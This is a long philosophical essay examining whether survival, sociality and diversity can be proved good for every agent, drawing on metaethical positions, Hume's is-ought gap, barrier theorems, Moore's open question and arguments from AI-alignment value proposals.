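# Can "survival is good", "sociality is good" and "diversity is good" be proved as universal moral truths?

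## What the three claims say, and who holds that morality is universal

A universal moral truth is a moral claim that is true for every agent, whatever that agent believes or wants. An agent here is anything that acts on goals, including humans and possibly some animals, machines or aliens. Philosophers have long disagreed about whether any such truths exist. People who believe in them often argue from examples, such as "survival is good", "sociality is good" and "diversity is good".

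Versions of all three claims appear in writing about how to give artificial intelligence (AI) defensible values. *Foundational Moral Values for AI Alignment* (2023), a paper that draws on moral philosophy, proposes five values based on what human existence requires: survival, society, education, truth and a sustainable existence across generations. *Morality as Cooperation Part I*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, presents the theory that human moral systems evolved because they helped social groups succeed and survive, and adds that many moral truths can be derived by logic. *Open-ended ethics of phenomena (a desiderata with universal morality)*, a forum post, argues for diversity by building a universal morality on open-endedness, roughly the world's capacity to keep producing new things. Its author asks readers to suppose that humans die out tomorrow and to compare possible futures, including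 a universe of dead matter in which nothing interesting ever happens.

These writers mean different kinds of good. The 2023 paper is about what humans need, while in the forum post variety has value even if no humans are left to enjoy it. Proving either claim would neither prove nor disprove the other, so nobody can judge whether the three claims are provable without first defining them. For example, "survival is good" is close to a truism on one reading, since anyone with plans for tomorrow has a reason to be alive then, but it contradicts itself on another.

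### Universal, accepted, absolute and objective

Four descriptions of moral claims are easy to confuse. A claim is universally true if it is true for every agent. It is universally accepted if every society or agent believes or follows it, which does not by itself make it true. It is absolute if it holds whatever the circumstances or consequences. It is objective if it is true independently of anyone's attitudes. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Anti-Realism* illustrates objectivity with a diamond. The diamond would still be carbon if everyone believed otherwise, but its price of $1,000 depends on what people think it is worth.

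A single claim, "breaking a promise is wrong", can have any one of these features without the other three.

If there are no moral facts, a moral claim that every society on Earth teaches and nobody doubts is universally accepted but not universally true. In *Moral realism*, the philosopher Jonathan Dancy (2011) compares agreement about right and wrong to agreement about bombs: people cannot make a bomb safe by agreeing that it is.

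Now suppose that an act is wrong when an ideal observer, an imaginary judge with full information and no bias, would disapprove of it. Suppose also that this observer would disapprove of anyone breaking a promise, except when a life is at stake, and that half of humanity disagrees. The claim that breaking promises is wrong is then universally true, but it is not universally accepted, it has exceptions, and it is not objective, because its truth depends on an attitude, even if only an imaginary one.

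The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes someone who thinks that different castes have different duties and, when asked why, answers that the universe is simply like that. If this person thinks that breaking a promise is wrong for only one caste, and that emergencies excuse it, the claim is objective but neither universal nor absolute. Finally, a small religious order might have conventions that determine what is wrong for its members and forbid breaking a promise even to save a life. The rule is absolute for members, but it is not universal, because it doesn't apply to anyone else, and not objective, because it would no longer hold if the order changed its conventions.

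The literature uses these terms less consistently. "Absolutism" in the Stanford entry means only that moral truth does not vary from group to group, which is the property called "universally true" here. Elsewhere the same word means that some acts are wrong whatever the consequences. Lu (2026), in *Meta-ethics and AI*, uses "universalism" for the view that some moral claims are true for everyone, and notes that people sometimes loosely call this "objectivism". According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, even many studies of whether ordinary people think morality is objective seem to have examined instead whether they think it is the same for everyone.

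Proving the three claims means showing that they are universally true. Evidence that every society values group life would show only that "sociality is good" is universally accepted. A case in which someone rightly gives up their life would refute the absolute version of "survival is good", but survival could still be good for every agent, even if other considerations sometimes outweigh it.

### What a proof would have to settle

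"Survival is good" is grammatically complete and still leaves out most of what a proof needs.

The claim "survival is good" leaves open whom survival is good for. Some things are good for a particular agent. The philosopher Peter Railton's example, as retold in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Naturalism* (2006), is a traveller named Lonnie who feels terrible and does not know that he is dehydrated. Clear fluids are objectively good for Lonnie because of his body and situation, whatever he believes. But this is a fact about what benefits Lonnie. It does not settle whether the world is better for his drinking, or whether a stranger has any reason to hand him a glass. Likewise, even if survival is good for the survivor, it does not follow that it is good that things survive.

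"Survival is good" could mean that survival is worth having for its own sake (a final value) or as a means to something else (an instrumental value). In *Utilitarianism*, the nineteenth-century philosopher John Stuart Mill argued that what can be proved depends on this distinction. Medicine can be proved good by showing that it produces health, provided people already grant that health is good. The value of health itself cannot be proved that way. Mill also observed that people can come to desire for its own sake something they first wanted as a means. Apart from what it buys, money is at first no more desirable than "any heap of glittering pebbles", yet many people come to want it for itself. Someone who treasures company for its own sake may have come to do so in the same way, so the strength of the feeling does not show which kind of value company has.

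The claim that survival is good also doesn't specify how much survival counts. Survival could be pro tanto good, meaning it is good as far as it goes but other considerations can outweigh it, or it could be overriding, meaning it outweighs everything else.

The choices look like this for each claim.

| | Of what? | Good for whom? | Final or instrumental? | Pro tanto or overriding? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
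| Survival | A person, a group, a species, a culture, any living thing | The survivor, those who depend on it, the world at large | Existing for its own sake, or for what a continuing life contains | Does it give way to suffering, or to other lives? |
| Sociality | Living in company, cooperating, caring about others | The member, the group, outsiders | Friendship for itself, or safety and food | Does it give way to a wish for solitude, or to harm done to outsiders? |
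| Diversity | Genes, species, cultures, opinions, kinds of mind | The varied individuals, their neighbours, nobody in particular | Variety for itself, or resilience and new ideas | Does it give way when the new variety is harmful? |

The "of what" column is hard to fill in for sociality. A gang that cooperates well at robbery is social, and so is a couple in love, but an argument that the couple's love is valuable doesn't establish that the gang's cooperation is. Diversity, unlike survival and sociality, requires a way of counting kinds. Ten species of beetle may be more or less diverse than five species from five different branches of life, depending on the measure, so a proof that diversity is good must specify which measure it uses.

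### "Survival is good", read of four things

The claim that survival is good is most plausible when it is about a person's survival. Most people want to go on living, and nearly everything else they want requires it, which supports the claim that survival has instrumental value. To argue that it also has final value, a defender has to say that being alive has value beyond the experiences, projects and relationships in a life, so that even a permanently unconscious patient's survival has some value. People disagree about whether it does. The claim that survival has overriding value looks less plausible, because it implies that a parent who dies to save a child acts wrongly. Even that verdict is hard to defend, since the child's survival is supposed to be overriding too.

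A species differs from a person. It can survive for a million years even though each of its members dies, and it can grow in numbers while its members live badly. The species itself has no experiences. If its survival is good for someone, it is good for its present members, its future members, or other creatures that depend on it, and each of these gives a different reason to preserve it. A defender can also coherently say that the survival of a species is good without being good for anyone, but the case for a person's survival does not support that view.

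A culture can disappear even when all its people survive. Its language and customs may die out while the former speakers live on comfortably in another language. A way of life can also persist because its members cannot leave. Someone may say that the survival of a slave-holding culture for centuries was good, even if the culture was bad in other ways, but they would have to accept that abolition destroyed something valuable when it ended the practices that made the culture what it was.

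Vaccination wiped out smallpox in the wild by 1980, and very few people regret it. But if "survival is good" applies to whatever reproduces itself, it applies to the smallpox virus too. A defender of the claim can respond in three ways. The first is to accept that the loss was real and say that the human lives saved far outweighed it. The second is to limit the claim to beings that have interests or can feel, which is reasonable but makes the argument depend mainly on interests or feeling rather than survival. The third is to say that survival was good only for the virus, in which case the claim gives humans no reason to care.

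The overriding reading contradicts itself here. If the survival of every living thing outweighed every other consideration, the patient's survival would outweigh the virus's, and the virus's would outweigh the patient's. (Biologists disagree about whether viruses are alive, but the same argument applies to a bacterium.) A weaker version, on which nothing outweighs survival, avoids the contradiction, but the doctor can't use it to choose between the patient and the infection. So anyone who applies the claim to all living things has to treat survival as having only pro tanto value.

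### Who holds that morality is universal

Moral realism is the view that some moral claims are true independently of anyone's attitudes. Some philosophers use the label more loosely. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Realism* (2005) defines it only as the view that moral claims purport to report facts and that some of them are true. Realists disagree about what sort of facts these are.

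Naturalists hold that moral facts are natural facts, which broadly scientific methods can investigate. Rosalind Hursthouse, who works in the tradition of Aristotle, holds that human life has four ends: survival, reproduction, characteristic enjoyment together with freedom from pain, and the good functioning of the group. A good human pursues these ends in the way reason directs. Philippa Foot draws a comparison with wolves, which live by hunting in packs, so a wolf that hunts alone is defective as a wolf. For a naturalist of this school, proof would be a correct account of the human form of life that includes survival and group living. Hursthouse's list covers both, but not diversity. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains, other naturalists, known as Cornell realists, compare goodness with health, which nobody observes directly but doctors infer from its typical causes and effects.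 Their proof would look like a well-supported theory in medicine. Naturalism's success depends on whether facts about living things can yield a conclusion about what is good.

G. E. Moore, the standard representative of non-naturalism, thought that basic moral truths could not be proved. In *Principia Ethica* (1903) he argued that goodness is a simple property, distinct from anything the sciences study, and that the basic truths about it are self-evident. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moore's Moral Philosophy* (2005) reports his view that any attempt to argue for such a truth from other propositions is a sign of "confusion". So he would have refused to derive the three claims, and would instead have asked people to clarify each one, imagine a universe containing only the thing in question, and consider whether that universe would be good. He did not think this method infallible.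 His results give the three claims mixed support. The chief goods he found obvious were aesthetic appreciation and personal love, which is a narrow form of sociality. He did not include bare survival among them.

Constitutivism tries to derive universal norms from the nature of action. It holds that some norms bind every agent because accepting them is part of being an agent, much as trying to checkmate is part of playing chess. Christine Korsgaard is its best-known defender; in David Velleman's version, every action aims at self-understanding. A constitutivist proof would show that anyone who acts is already committed to the value, so that even a person who denies it relies on it. Korsgaard also belongs to a wider group, the constructivists, who hold that normative truths depend on what rational agents would agree to under specified conditions. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Constructivism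 in Metaethics* (2011) says the approach appeals because it promises truths that have authority over us but do not depend on anyone's actual judgments. By the definitions above, such truths would be universal but not fully objective.

Many religious believers hold that universal morality comes from God. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Divine Command Theory* explains that divine command theorists base all moral obligation on God's commands or nature, and hold that the right act is the one God requires. A proof would have to establish that God exists and has commanded the thing in question. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Theological Voluntarism* sets out a version in which the one supreme obligation is to obey God. A proof would then also have to establish that obligation, and basing it on a command would be circular. The three claims raise a further difficulty because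 they are about what is good. Robert Adams, a leading modern defender of the theory, holds that for an act to be obligatory is for God to command it. But *Divine Command Theories of Ethics* notes that Adams also argues that commands do not account for goodness. On his theory, a commandment against killing would give everyone a duty not to kill, but "survival is good" would still need separate support.

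### Who denies it

Relativists hold that moral claims can be true, but only relative to a person or group. Gilbert Harman suggested that people who seem to disagree about morality may both be right, because each claim is true relative to something left unstated. A relativist can accept a proof that sociality is good by the standards of a given society. Extending the proof to everyone would require checking the standards of every society and every agent, and a single hermit whose consistent standards don't favor sociality could be a counterexample.

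Expressivists think that the request for proof misunderstands what moral sentences do. A. J. Ayer, an early expressivist, held that "stealing money is wrong" states nothing true or false, and is like saying "Stealing money!!" in a tone of disapproval. "Diversity is good" would then be a kind of cheer. Nobody can prove a cheer, though one can show people that their attitudes clash. Ayer's version has trouble explaining why people reason with moral sentences, put them after "if" and call them true, just as they do with factual sentences. Later expressivists such as Simon Blackburn answer by allowing the word "true" in a thin sense, in which calling a claim true only repeats it. An expressivist can then say "it is true that survival is good" and still be expressing an attitude.

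The error theorist J. L. Mackie thought that moral claims try to state facts, and concluded that they are all untrue. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy compares this position to atheism, since atheists accept that believers are trying to describe something when they talk about God but think it doesn't exist. To satisfy Mackie, a proof would have to show that something has a property that requires every agent to act in certain ways, whatever the agent wants. He thought that nothing has such a property, so he expected every proposed proof to assume it at some point.

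None of these labels settles whether morality has exceptionless rules. Moore was a firm realist, and he held that the right act is the one that produces the most good. On that view, it is right to break any rule about acts, including "preserve life", when doing so would produce more good. A realist can believe that survival is good for every agent, regardless of anyone's opinion, and still think that people should often sacrifice it. A rule can also be absolute without any objective moral facts behind it, as in the case of the religious order with its unbreakable promises.

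### Three standards of proof

The most demanding standard is a valid argument from premises that every agent must accept. Validity is easy to achieve, since "survival is good, therefore survival is good" is a valid argument, but premises that everyone must accept are hard to find. David Hume pointed out in the eighteenth century that no conclusion about what ought to be follows from premises solely about what is, so the argument needs at least one moral premise that nobody can reject. A few candidates exist, such as "other things equal, pleasure is good", but the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes them as too abstract, or too unspecific in their implications, to justify much on their own. Among philosophers, constitutivists aim at this standard most directly.

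A less demanding proof starts from axioms that a reasonable person could contest. One such proof for survival has three premises: human flourishing is good, no human can flourish without surviving, and whatever is necessary for a good thing is good as a means. It follows that human survival is good as a means. The argument is valid, and a computer could check it, but it proves nothing to someone who rejects the first premise. The third premise is also doubtful, because falling ill is necessary for recovering from an illness, yet people don't call falling ill good for that reason. Even if the premises are accepted, the conclusion covers only humans and does not show that survival is good in itself.

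The contestable axiom often goes unstated. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Non-Naturalism*, someone concludes that drinking beer is good because it is pleasant, which assumes that whatever is pleasant is good. A premise that links a description to a moral conclusion in this way is a bridge premise. The argument "All living things strive to survive, so survival is good" needs one too, perhaps "whatever all living things pursue is good", which is at least as disputable as the conclusion.

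Most arguments people offer for the three claims support them without proving them. Mill wrote that "questions of ultimate ends are not amenable to direct proof", but he did not think this left the choice of ends to blind impulse. He argued that proof also has a "larger meaning", which covers considerations that can lead a thinking person to accept or reject a doctrine. His argument for happiness was that people desire it, which he took to be the only possible evidence that it is desirable. The same reasoning would support survival, but with the same weakness, because it infers that something is worth wanting from the fact that people want it.

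General moral principles also gain support when they fit people's judgments about particular cases. When the two conflict, people revise whichever seems less secure, and they gain confidence as the two come to agree, roughly as scientists adjust theories and observations to each other. Some realists argue that asking for more would be unfair to ethics. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy observes that no set of non-biological premises entails a biological conclusion either, and nobody infers that biology is unjustified. This reply shows that the lack of a strict proof is no reason to give up on the three claims, but their defenders still have to produce the evidence.

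## Trying to derive "good" from facts about living things

The most common argument for "survival is good" starts from biology. Bacteria swim away from poisons, plants grow towards light and gazelles run from cheetahs, and many people infer that survival must be worth having. Written out, the argument is short:

1. Every living thing acts to survive.
2. Therefore, survival is good.

The premise is not quite true. A worker honeybee usually dies after stinging a mammal, and a female octopus typically stops eating while she guards her eggs and dies around the time they hatch. Natural selection favours whatever spreads genes, as models of selection show in detail, and staying alive is only one way to do that. But even if the premise had no exceptions, the argument would still need a bridge premise:

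1. Every living thing acts to survive.
2. Whatever every living thing acts to achieve is good.
3. Therefore, survival is good.

This version is valid, so anyone who rejects the conclusion has to reject a premise. Natural selection would have made living things strive to survive whether or not survival was good, which weakens the obvious argument for premise 2, that so much striving seems to be evidence of value. Living things also don't all strive for the same outcome. A gazelle acts to keep itself alive, and so does the cheetah chasing it. If premise 2 covers what each animal pursues, then the gazelle's escape and the cheetah's meal are both good. A defender can say instead that each animal's survival is good only for that animal, but then, as with the smallpox virus, nobody else has a reason to care.

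The argument for sociality has a more modest bridge:

1. Humans evolved to live in groups and do badly alone.
2. Whatever a species needs in order to do well is good for its members.
3. Therefore, living in groups is good for humans.

Many people would accept this bridging premise because it is about benefit, but the argument cannot show that sociality is good for every agent. Tigers live mostly alone, so by the same reasoning solitude is good for them.

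For diversity, the usual argument is about resilience:

1. Varied populations withstand disease and change better than uniform ones.
2. Whatever helps a population survive is good.
3. Therefore, diversity is good.

A standard example is Ireland in the 1840s, where farmers relied heavily on one potato variety, the Lumper, which had almost no resistance to blight. But premise 2 assumes that the survival of populations is good, so this argument is no stronger than the argument for survival, and it gives diversity value only as a means to survival.

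### Hume's gap between "is" and "ought"

In *A Treatise of Human Nature* (1739), David Hume complained that writers on morality begin with statements using "is", about the existence of God or human life, and then switch without comment to statements using "ought". Since "ought" expresses something new, he wanted them to explain how they could deduce it from premises "entirely different from it".

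Hume did not object to bridge premises as such, and Pigden points out in *On the Triviality of Hume's Law* that Hume used one himself. He defined virtue as any quality that gives a spectator "the pleasing sentiment of approbation", and then treated it as a question of fact which qualities do so. Pigden reads Hume as making a point about logic, that the conclusion of a valid argument cannot contain anything that is not already in its premises.

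The same gap appears when engineers try to teach AI systems values from records of human choices. Spizzirri (2026) observes in *The Specification Trap* that someone may pick answer A over answer B because of a deep ethical commitment, a whim or a misunderstanding, and the record is the same in each case.

### Prior's dilemma

In 1960 the New Zealand logician Arthur Prior argued that Hume's claim, which he had earlier defended, is false. His method applies to the sentence "living things seek survival, or survival is good", which is either moral or not.

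Suppose it is moral. Then this argument goes from a fact to a moral conclusion:

1. Living things seek survival.
2. Therefore, living things seek survival, or survival is good.

It is valid, because a true statement remains true when someone adds "or" and another statement to it.

Now suppose the sentence is not moral. Then this argument crosses the gap instead:

1. Living things seek survival, or survival is good.
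2. Living things do not seek survival.
3. Therefore, survival is good.

This is valid too, since ruling out one of two alternatives leaves the other. Whether we classify the "or" sentence as moral or not, a moral conclusion follows from non-moral premises. In Prior's own example, which Pigden (2025) retells in *Barriers to Entailment*, the fact was that the English commonly drink tea, and the moral claim was that every New Zealander should be shot.

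Neither argument helps prove that survival is good. The premise of the shorter one also entails "living things seek survival, or survival is bad". The longer one requires denying the fact about living things that the biological argument starts from.

One could defend Hume's claim by classing the "or" sentence as mixed, meaning neither moral nor factual. Humberstone, in *A Farewell to Fragility*, objects that Hume's claim is supposed to rule out reaching a moral conclusion from anything outside morality, including mixed sentences. Greg Restall and Gillian Russell (2010), in *Barriers to Consequence*, nevertheless proved a version of Hume's claim that leaves mixed sentences unclassified. Vranas (2010), in *Comments on Greg Restall & Gillian Russell's "Barriers to Implication"*, showed that their theorem doesn't cover "Every citizen ought to vote", which counts as mixed because it amounts to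 "each person either is not a citizen or ought to vote".

The bridge premise "whatever all living things pursue is good" has the same form, so Restall and Russell had not ruled out deriving it from facts. This is possible in one odd case. If nobody is a citizen, then "every citizen ought to vote" is true, because no citizen can make it false. Likewise, if there is nothing that all living things pursue, the bridge premise is automatically true. But then it is false that they all pursue survival, so the argument still fails.

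### How the barrier theorems answer Prior

Several logicians have restated Hume's claim so that Prior's examples no longer refute it, and then proved the restated version. These results are called barrier theorems.

Pigden noticed that Prior's trick also works with words that have nothing to do with morality. "Living things seek survival" also entails "living things seek survival or survival is a hedgehog" (the hedgehog is Pigden's example). The argument stays valid whatever word of the same grammatical type replaces "hedgehog", so Pigden calls the word vacuous. He proved in 1989 that in standard logic no term of this type can appear non-vacuously in the conclusion of a valid argument unless it also appears in the premises. "Good" is vacuous in Prior's shorter argument and already appears in the premises of the longer one. Critics object that the proof does not apply to "ought" if "ought"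 is a logical operator, as "necessarily" is in many logics. This objection matters less for the three claims, because "good" is an ordinary predicate in "survival is good".

Gerhard Schurz (1997) treated "ought" as a logical operator. As Pigden explains the result, if facts alone entail a conclusion containing "ought", then whatever the "ought" applies to can be replaced with anything else, including its opposite. Any facts about living things that entailed a sentence containing "we ought to preserve life" would also entail the same sentence with "we ought not to preserve life" in its place. This holds in logics that contain no principle linking "is" with "ought". Schurz also examined logics with the most plausible of these principles, such as "ought implies can". In those logics, facts can show that something ought to be so only if they also show that it is so. A proof from facts that an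 animal ought to survive would therefore also prove that it does survive.

Gratzl and Pavlović (2023) obtained a related result in *Is, Ought, and Cut* by analysing the structure of proofs. They showed that, in a range of logics of obligation, no purely normative conclusion follows non-trivially from purely descriptive premises, or vice versa.

The most general answer comes from Gillian Russell, in *How to Prove Hume's Law*, whose idea is to hold the facts fixed and vary only the norms. Each of Russell's models contains a set of possible worlds, one of which is the actual world, and a smaller set of "superb" worlds. "It ought to be that p" is true when p holds in every superb world. A sentence is normative if, in at least one model, it is true but would become false after a change in which worlds count as superb. Otherwise it is descriptive. The theorem is then:

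*Descriptive premises do not entail a normative conclusion, unless the conclusion stays true in every model of the premises however the set of superb worlds changes.*

To prove this, suppose the exception does not apply. Then in some model the premises are true, but some change to the superb worlds would make the conclusion false. The premises are descriptive, so they stay true after the change. The changed model has true premises and a false conclusion, so the argument is invalid.

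Russell's general theorem allows other ways of varying models, so the method used for "ought" also works for "good". Each model includes a list of the things that are good, and only that list can change. In one model, every living thing seeks survival and survival is on the list. Removing survival from the list gives a second model, in which every fact about living things is the same but "survival is good" is false. The argument from "every living thing seeks survival" to "survival is good" is therefore invalid.

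The theorem also covers both of Prior's arguments. The shorter one falls under the exception, because when living things seek survival, "living things seek survival, or survival is good" is true whatever is on the list. Taken together, the premises of the longer argument are not descriptive, because they depend on what is good. If living things do not seek survival, the "or" sentence can be true only if survival is on the list.

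Russell, quoted by Humberstone, argues that the exception does not reduce the theorem to "facts never entail values, unless they do", because the exception requires more than validity. The conclusion must hold under every possible set of norms, so it can't show which norms are correct. One of the few interesting cases uses "ought implies can": if no animal can live forever, then it is not true that any animal ought to.

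### What the theorems leave open

Together these results show that deducing "survival is good" from facts about what living things do requires a further premise about what is good. They leave open whether survival is good and whether any such premise is true.

They also don't support the expressivist view that moral sentences state no facts. Russell proves similar barriers to deducing claims about the future from claims about the past, and general laws from particular cases. As Pigden remarks, nobody concludes from these that claims about the future are neither true nor false.

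Some philosophers think that natural facts entail moral ones because two situations cannot differ morally unless they also differ in some natural respect. Pigden replies that even if certain natural facts make survival good in every possible world, the claim that they do is not a truth of logic. Anyone who relies on this claim still has to state it and argue for it.

That argument need not be a deduction. A forum post, *in defense of the gap*, suggests that Russell's theorem limits moral realists to abduction, arguing that their view best explains the evidence. This is too strict, since G. E. Moore thought people could simply see that basic moral claims are true. But many naturalists do argue by abduction.

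Woods and Maguire argue in *Model Theory, Hume's Dictum, and the Priority of Ethical Theory* that theorems of this type settle in advance which sentences count as purely factual. Their main example is John Searle's view that saying "I promise to give you five dollars" creates an obligation by virtue of what promising is. Searle meant this as a counterexample to Hume. But if he is right about the meaning, the norms cannot vary while the promise stays fixed, so the theorems classify the report of the promise as normative and no longer count his argument as a counterexample. The same could happen with biology. Someone who thinks that "healthy" and "defective" are evaluative words, and that nobody can describe an organism properly without them, can accept every barrier theorem and still argue from biology to value.

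### Moore's open question

Defining "good" as "promotes survival" would remove the need for a further moral premise, but Moore's open question argument is meant to rule out definitions of this kind. Anyone who understands the words can see that "Fritz is a bachelor, but is he unmarried?" is a silly question. "This promotes survival, but is it good?" is a sensible question, which a doctor deciding whether to prolong a painful death may have to ask, so the two expressions do not mean the same thing. Moore thought that every definition of "good" in natural terms would fail in this way, and he concluded that goodness is not a natural property.

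His conclusion goes further than his evidence. Water is H2O, but a competent speaker in 1700 could still have asked whether it was. Chemists had to discover the answer, because no amount of thinking about the word "water" would have given it. Pigden uses this example to separate three claims, each of which could be true while the next is false: that logic alone cannot take us from facts to values, that moral words do not mean the same as natural ones, and that moral facts are not natural facts.

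Moore's argument still rules out proving "survival is good" by definition. A naturalist who claims that goodness is survival, as water is H2O, needs the kind of evidence chemists had. The fact that water is H2O explains how it boils, freezes and dissolves salt, so survival would have to explain something about goodness equally well.

Derek Parfit doubted that such evidence could exist, because he thought normative and natural facts are too different to be identical, just as a river could not be a sonnet. O'Donovan (2022), in *Meta-Ethical Naturalism and the Fact/Value Dichotomy*, replies on the naturalists' behalf that descriptive and evaluative language do not differ so fundamentally.

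### The naturalists' best case

Richard Boyd, one of the Cornell realists, developed the comparison with science in the 1980s. He started from kinds that have no tidy definition, such as biological species. Members of a species share many features, though no single one is essential, and common ancestry and interbreeding keep these features occurring together. Boyd thought that goodness is a similar cluster, made up of things that meet important human needs, including health, friendship, cooperation, control over one's own life, and art. These goods tend to support one another, and social arrangements such as mutual respect and democracy help keep them together. People can talk about goodness without knowing exactly what is in the cluster, just as they talked about water before they knew its composition.

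If Boyd is right, the case for sociality is strong, because friendship and cooperation belong to the cluster of goods. Survival is necessary for enjoying any of them. The case for diversity is weaker and depends on showing that variety helps sustain the other goods. Boyd's view also avoids the simplest objections to the biological argument, since it identifies goodness with a broad pattern in human life rather than with whatever organisms seek.

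Philippa Foot and Michael Thompson begin with the way people describe living things. Thompson observed that sentences such as "the wolf hunts in packs" describe how a species lives, not how often its members do something. "The mayfly breeds shortly before dying" is true even though most mayflies die before they can breed. Such sentences also provide a standard for members of the species, which is why Foot calls a wolf that does not hunt with its pack defective.

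For Foot, a typical feature sets a standard only if it contributes to how the species maintains itself and reproduces. She supposed that the blue patch on a blue tit's head plays no part in the bird's life, in which case a blue tit without one would have nothing wrong with it. Foot argued that people evaluate human beings in the same way. Humans depend on trusting one another, so she considered a person who cannot keep a promise defective as a human, much as the lone wolf is defective as a wolf.

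This doesn't break Hume's rule, because Foot and Thompson think their description of the wolf already includes a value judgment. It also supports sociality better than it supports survival. Foot thought that people who accepted execution rather than serve the Nazis had acted well as human beings. So on her view, survival is at most a good that other considerations can outweigh.

### Moral Twin Earth and cruel adaptations

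In the early 1990s Terence Horgan and Mark Timmons attacked the comparison between "good" and "water". They adapted Hilary Putnam's thought experiment about a planet where the clear liquid in the lakes is a compound called XYZ instead of H2O, and people call it "water". If a visitor from Earth says "water is H2O" and a local says "no, it isn't", they aren't disagreeing, because they are talking about different liquids.

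On an imagined planet, people use "good" to praise, blame and decide what to do, just as we do, but a different natural property guides their use of the word. On Earth that property might be Boyd's cluster, and on the other planet it might be whatever makes a family line last. A local says abandoning sick infants is good, and a visitor from Earth says it is not. If "good" works like "water", both may be right, because they are talking about different things. To most people this looks like a real disagreement, which suggests that "good" does not work like "water".

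Naturalists have several answers. Janice Dowell argues that English speakers have no special insight into the words of an imaginary language, so their impression that the two people disagree is poor evidence. Others say that both words refer to the same property because they have the same role in people's lives, in which case one population is mistaken about it. This keeps morality universal, but naturalists must then explain why that property is the right one for both planets. A third answer is that the two people disagree about what to do, as people choosing between a walk and a film can even when they agree on all the facts. This answer is plausible, but it does not help anyone who wants a universal proof, because it implies that "survival is good" could be true in our sense of the word without giving people on the other planet any reason to change their behaviour.

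Boyd would accept part of that result. He is an externalist, meaning he thinks someone can judge a thing good without being motivated to pursue it. On his view, "human friendship is good" is true for every agent, just as "water is H2O" is, but an alien could agree that human friendship is good without caring about it.

Cruel traits pose a different problem. When male lions take over a pride, they often kill the cubs, which makes the mothers fertile again sooner. Some wasps lay their eggs inside living caterpillars, which the larvae then eat. These traits help the animals' lineages continue. If whatever helps a lineage survive is good, then these traits are good, and a similar trait in humans would be good too. Most people would give up that bridge premise before accepting this conclusion.

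Boyd can say that cruelty is outside the cluster because it damages trust, health and friendship. This is plausible for cruelty within a community. But a community could be healthy, friendly and cooperative while living off slaves. Boyd would then have to show that domination eventually harms the dominators, or count the slaves' needs equally from the start, which is a moral assumption.

Foot can accept that a lion who spares the cubs is defective, since this implies nothing about how people should behave. Human tendencies are a harder case. Suppose biologists found that hostility to strangers had helped human groups survive for most of our history. A friendly person might then seem defective. Foot and Rosalind Hursthouse would reply that humans, unlike lions, can ask whether there is a reason to act as their ancestors did, and that a good human life follows reason. This reply avoids the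 conclusion that friendliness is a defect, but it also means that facts about the species no longer settle what is good, because something else has to determine which natural tendencies reason endorses.

John McDowell illustrated the difficulty by imagining that one of Foot's wolves acquires reason. It knows that wolves need to hunt together, but it wonders whether to let the others hunt and still take a share of the meat. The fact that wolves hunt in packs does not answer its question. Foot's defenders can reply that a creature with reason has a new form of life with its own standards. That may be right, but they then have to show that those standards include cooperation.

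### Which conditional proofs succeed

In the safest proof, an agent has a goal that it can reach only by staying alive, so survival is useful to that agent for reaching that goal. This applies to any such agent, human or not. Because "useful for" describes a factual relation, the proof doesn't have to derive an "ought" from an "is". It gives survival only instrumental value, and it fails when the agent's death would serve the goal better.

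A proof that sociality is good succeeds if whatever a species needs in order to do well is good for its members. Company is then pro tanto good for humans and wolves but not for tigers, and the proof does not cover an agent that belongs to no species. If Boyd has identified goodness correctly, we can draw the stronger conclusion that friendship and cooperation among humans are good whatever any agent thinks.

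The proof for diversity shows that variety in a population is good as a means if it is good that the population lasts and if variety helps it last in its circumstances. Either condition can fail. Variety among smallpox viruses would have made the disease harder to eradicate, and few people would call that good.

None of these proofs shows that survival, sociality or diversity is valuable as an end for every agent. Proving this requires a premise that no agent can reject, and facts about organisms do not provide one. Alan Gewirth looked for such a premise in what people commit themselves to whenever they act.

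## Arguments that denying these values is self-defeating

Some statements defeat themselves when spoken, such as "I am not speaking." Several philosophers think that rejecting survival or cooperation is self-defeating in a similar way, because people have to rely on these values to reject them. If so, nobody would need to derive conclusions about what is good from facts about living things alone, because the objector would already have accepted the missing premise about value.

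### Extinction and the end of valuing

Betty Li Hou and Brian Patrick Green use this strategy in *Foundational Moral Values for AI Alignment* to defend their five values, which include survival and society. They argue by reductio ad absurdum, which means assuming the opposite of a claim and showing that it leads to an absurdity. For survival, the argument is:

1. Suppose that people value human extinction and pursue it.
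2. If they succeed, no humans will be left.
3. Humans are the only known organisms capable of moral evaluation.
4. So nobody will be left to value anything.
5. So people who value extinction value the end of valuing, which is a contradiction.
6. Therefore, people should not seek extinction.

The arguments for the other four values have the same form. If everyone chose complete isolation, supply chains would collapse and the current generation would die. Without care and education there would be no next generation, and people who sought falsehood would soon drink poison or walk off cliffs. Each of these arguments ends in extinction, so the case for all five values depends on the argument about extinction. Hou and Green apply the values to groups rather than to each individual, so some people can die in war, stay childless or live apart as long as enough others do not.

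Part of this argument comes from the philosopher Hans Jonas. Under Immanuel Kant's categorical imperative, people should act only on principles they could will everyone to follow, which presupposes that there are people to follow them. Jonas therefore proposed a prior imperative, that humankind must exist. But the charge of contradiction goes beyond Jonas, who denied in *The Imperative of Responsibility* that the thought of humanity coming to an end involves any self-contradiction. He tried instead to base his imperative on a theory of nature in which the capacity to have purposes is good in itself.

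### Must a valuer value the conditions of valuing?

Jonas was right that there is no contradiction. A committee must exist to vote, but it can still vote to dissolve itself, because it only stops existing after the vote. In the same way, people can value an outcome now that would leave nobody to value anything later.

Hou and Green could reply that the inconsistency is practical, because anyone who values something must also value whatever makes valuing possible. This resembles a more plausible principle, that anyone who wants an end has a reason to want the means to it. But valuing a thing is often not a means to it. Someone who loves a rainforest wants the trees to stand, and they can stand without anyone valuing them. An antinatalist, who thinks it wrong to create new people because they will suffer, wants an absence of suffering, which does not require anyone to exist. Friendship and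 justice are different, since they cannot exist without people. Anyone who values friendship for its own sake has a good reason to oppose extinction, but that reason comes from the value of friendship.

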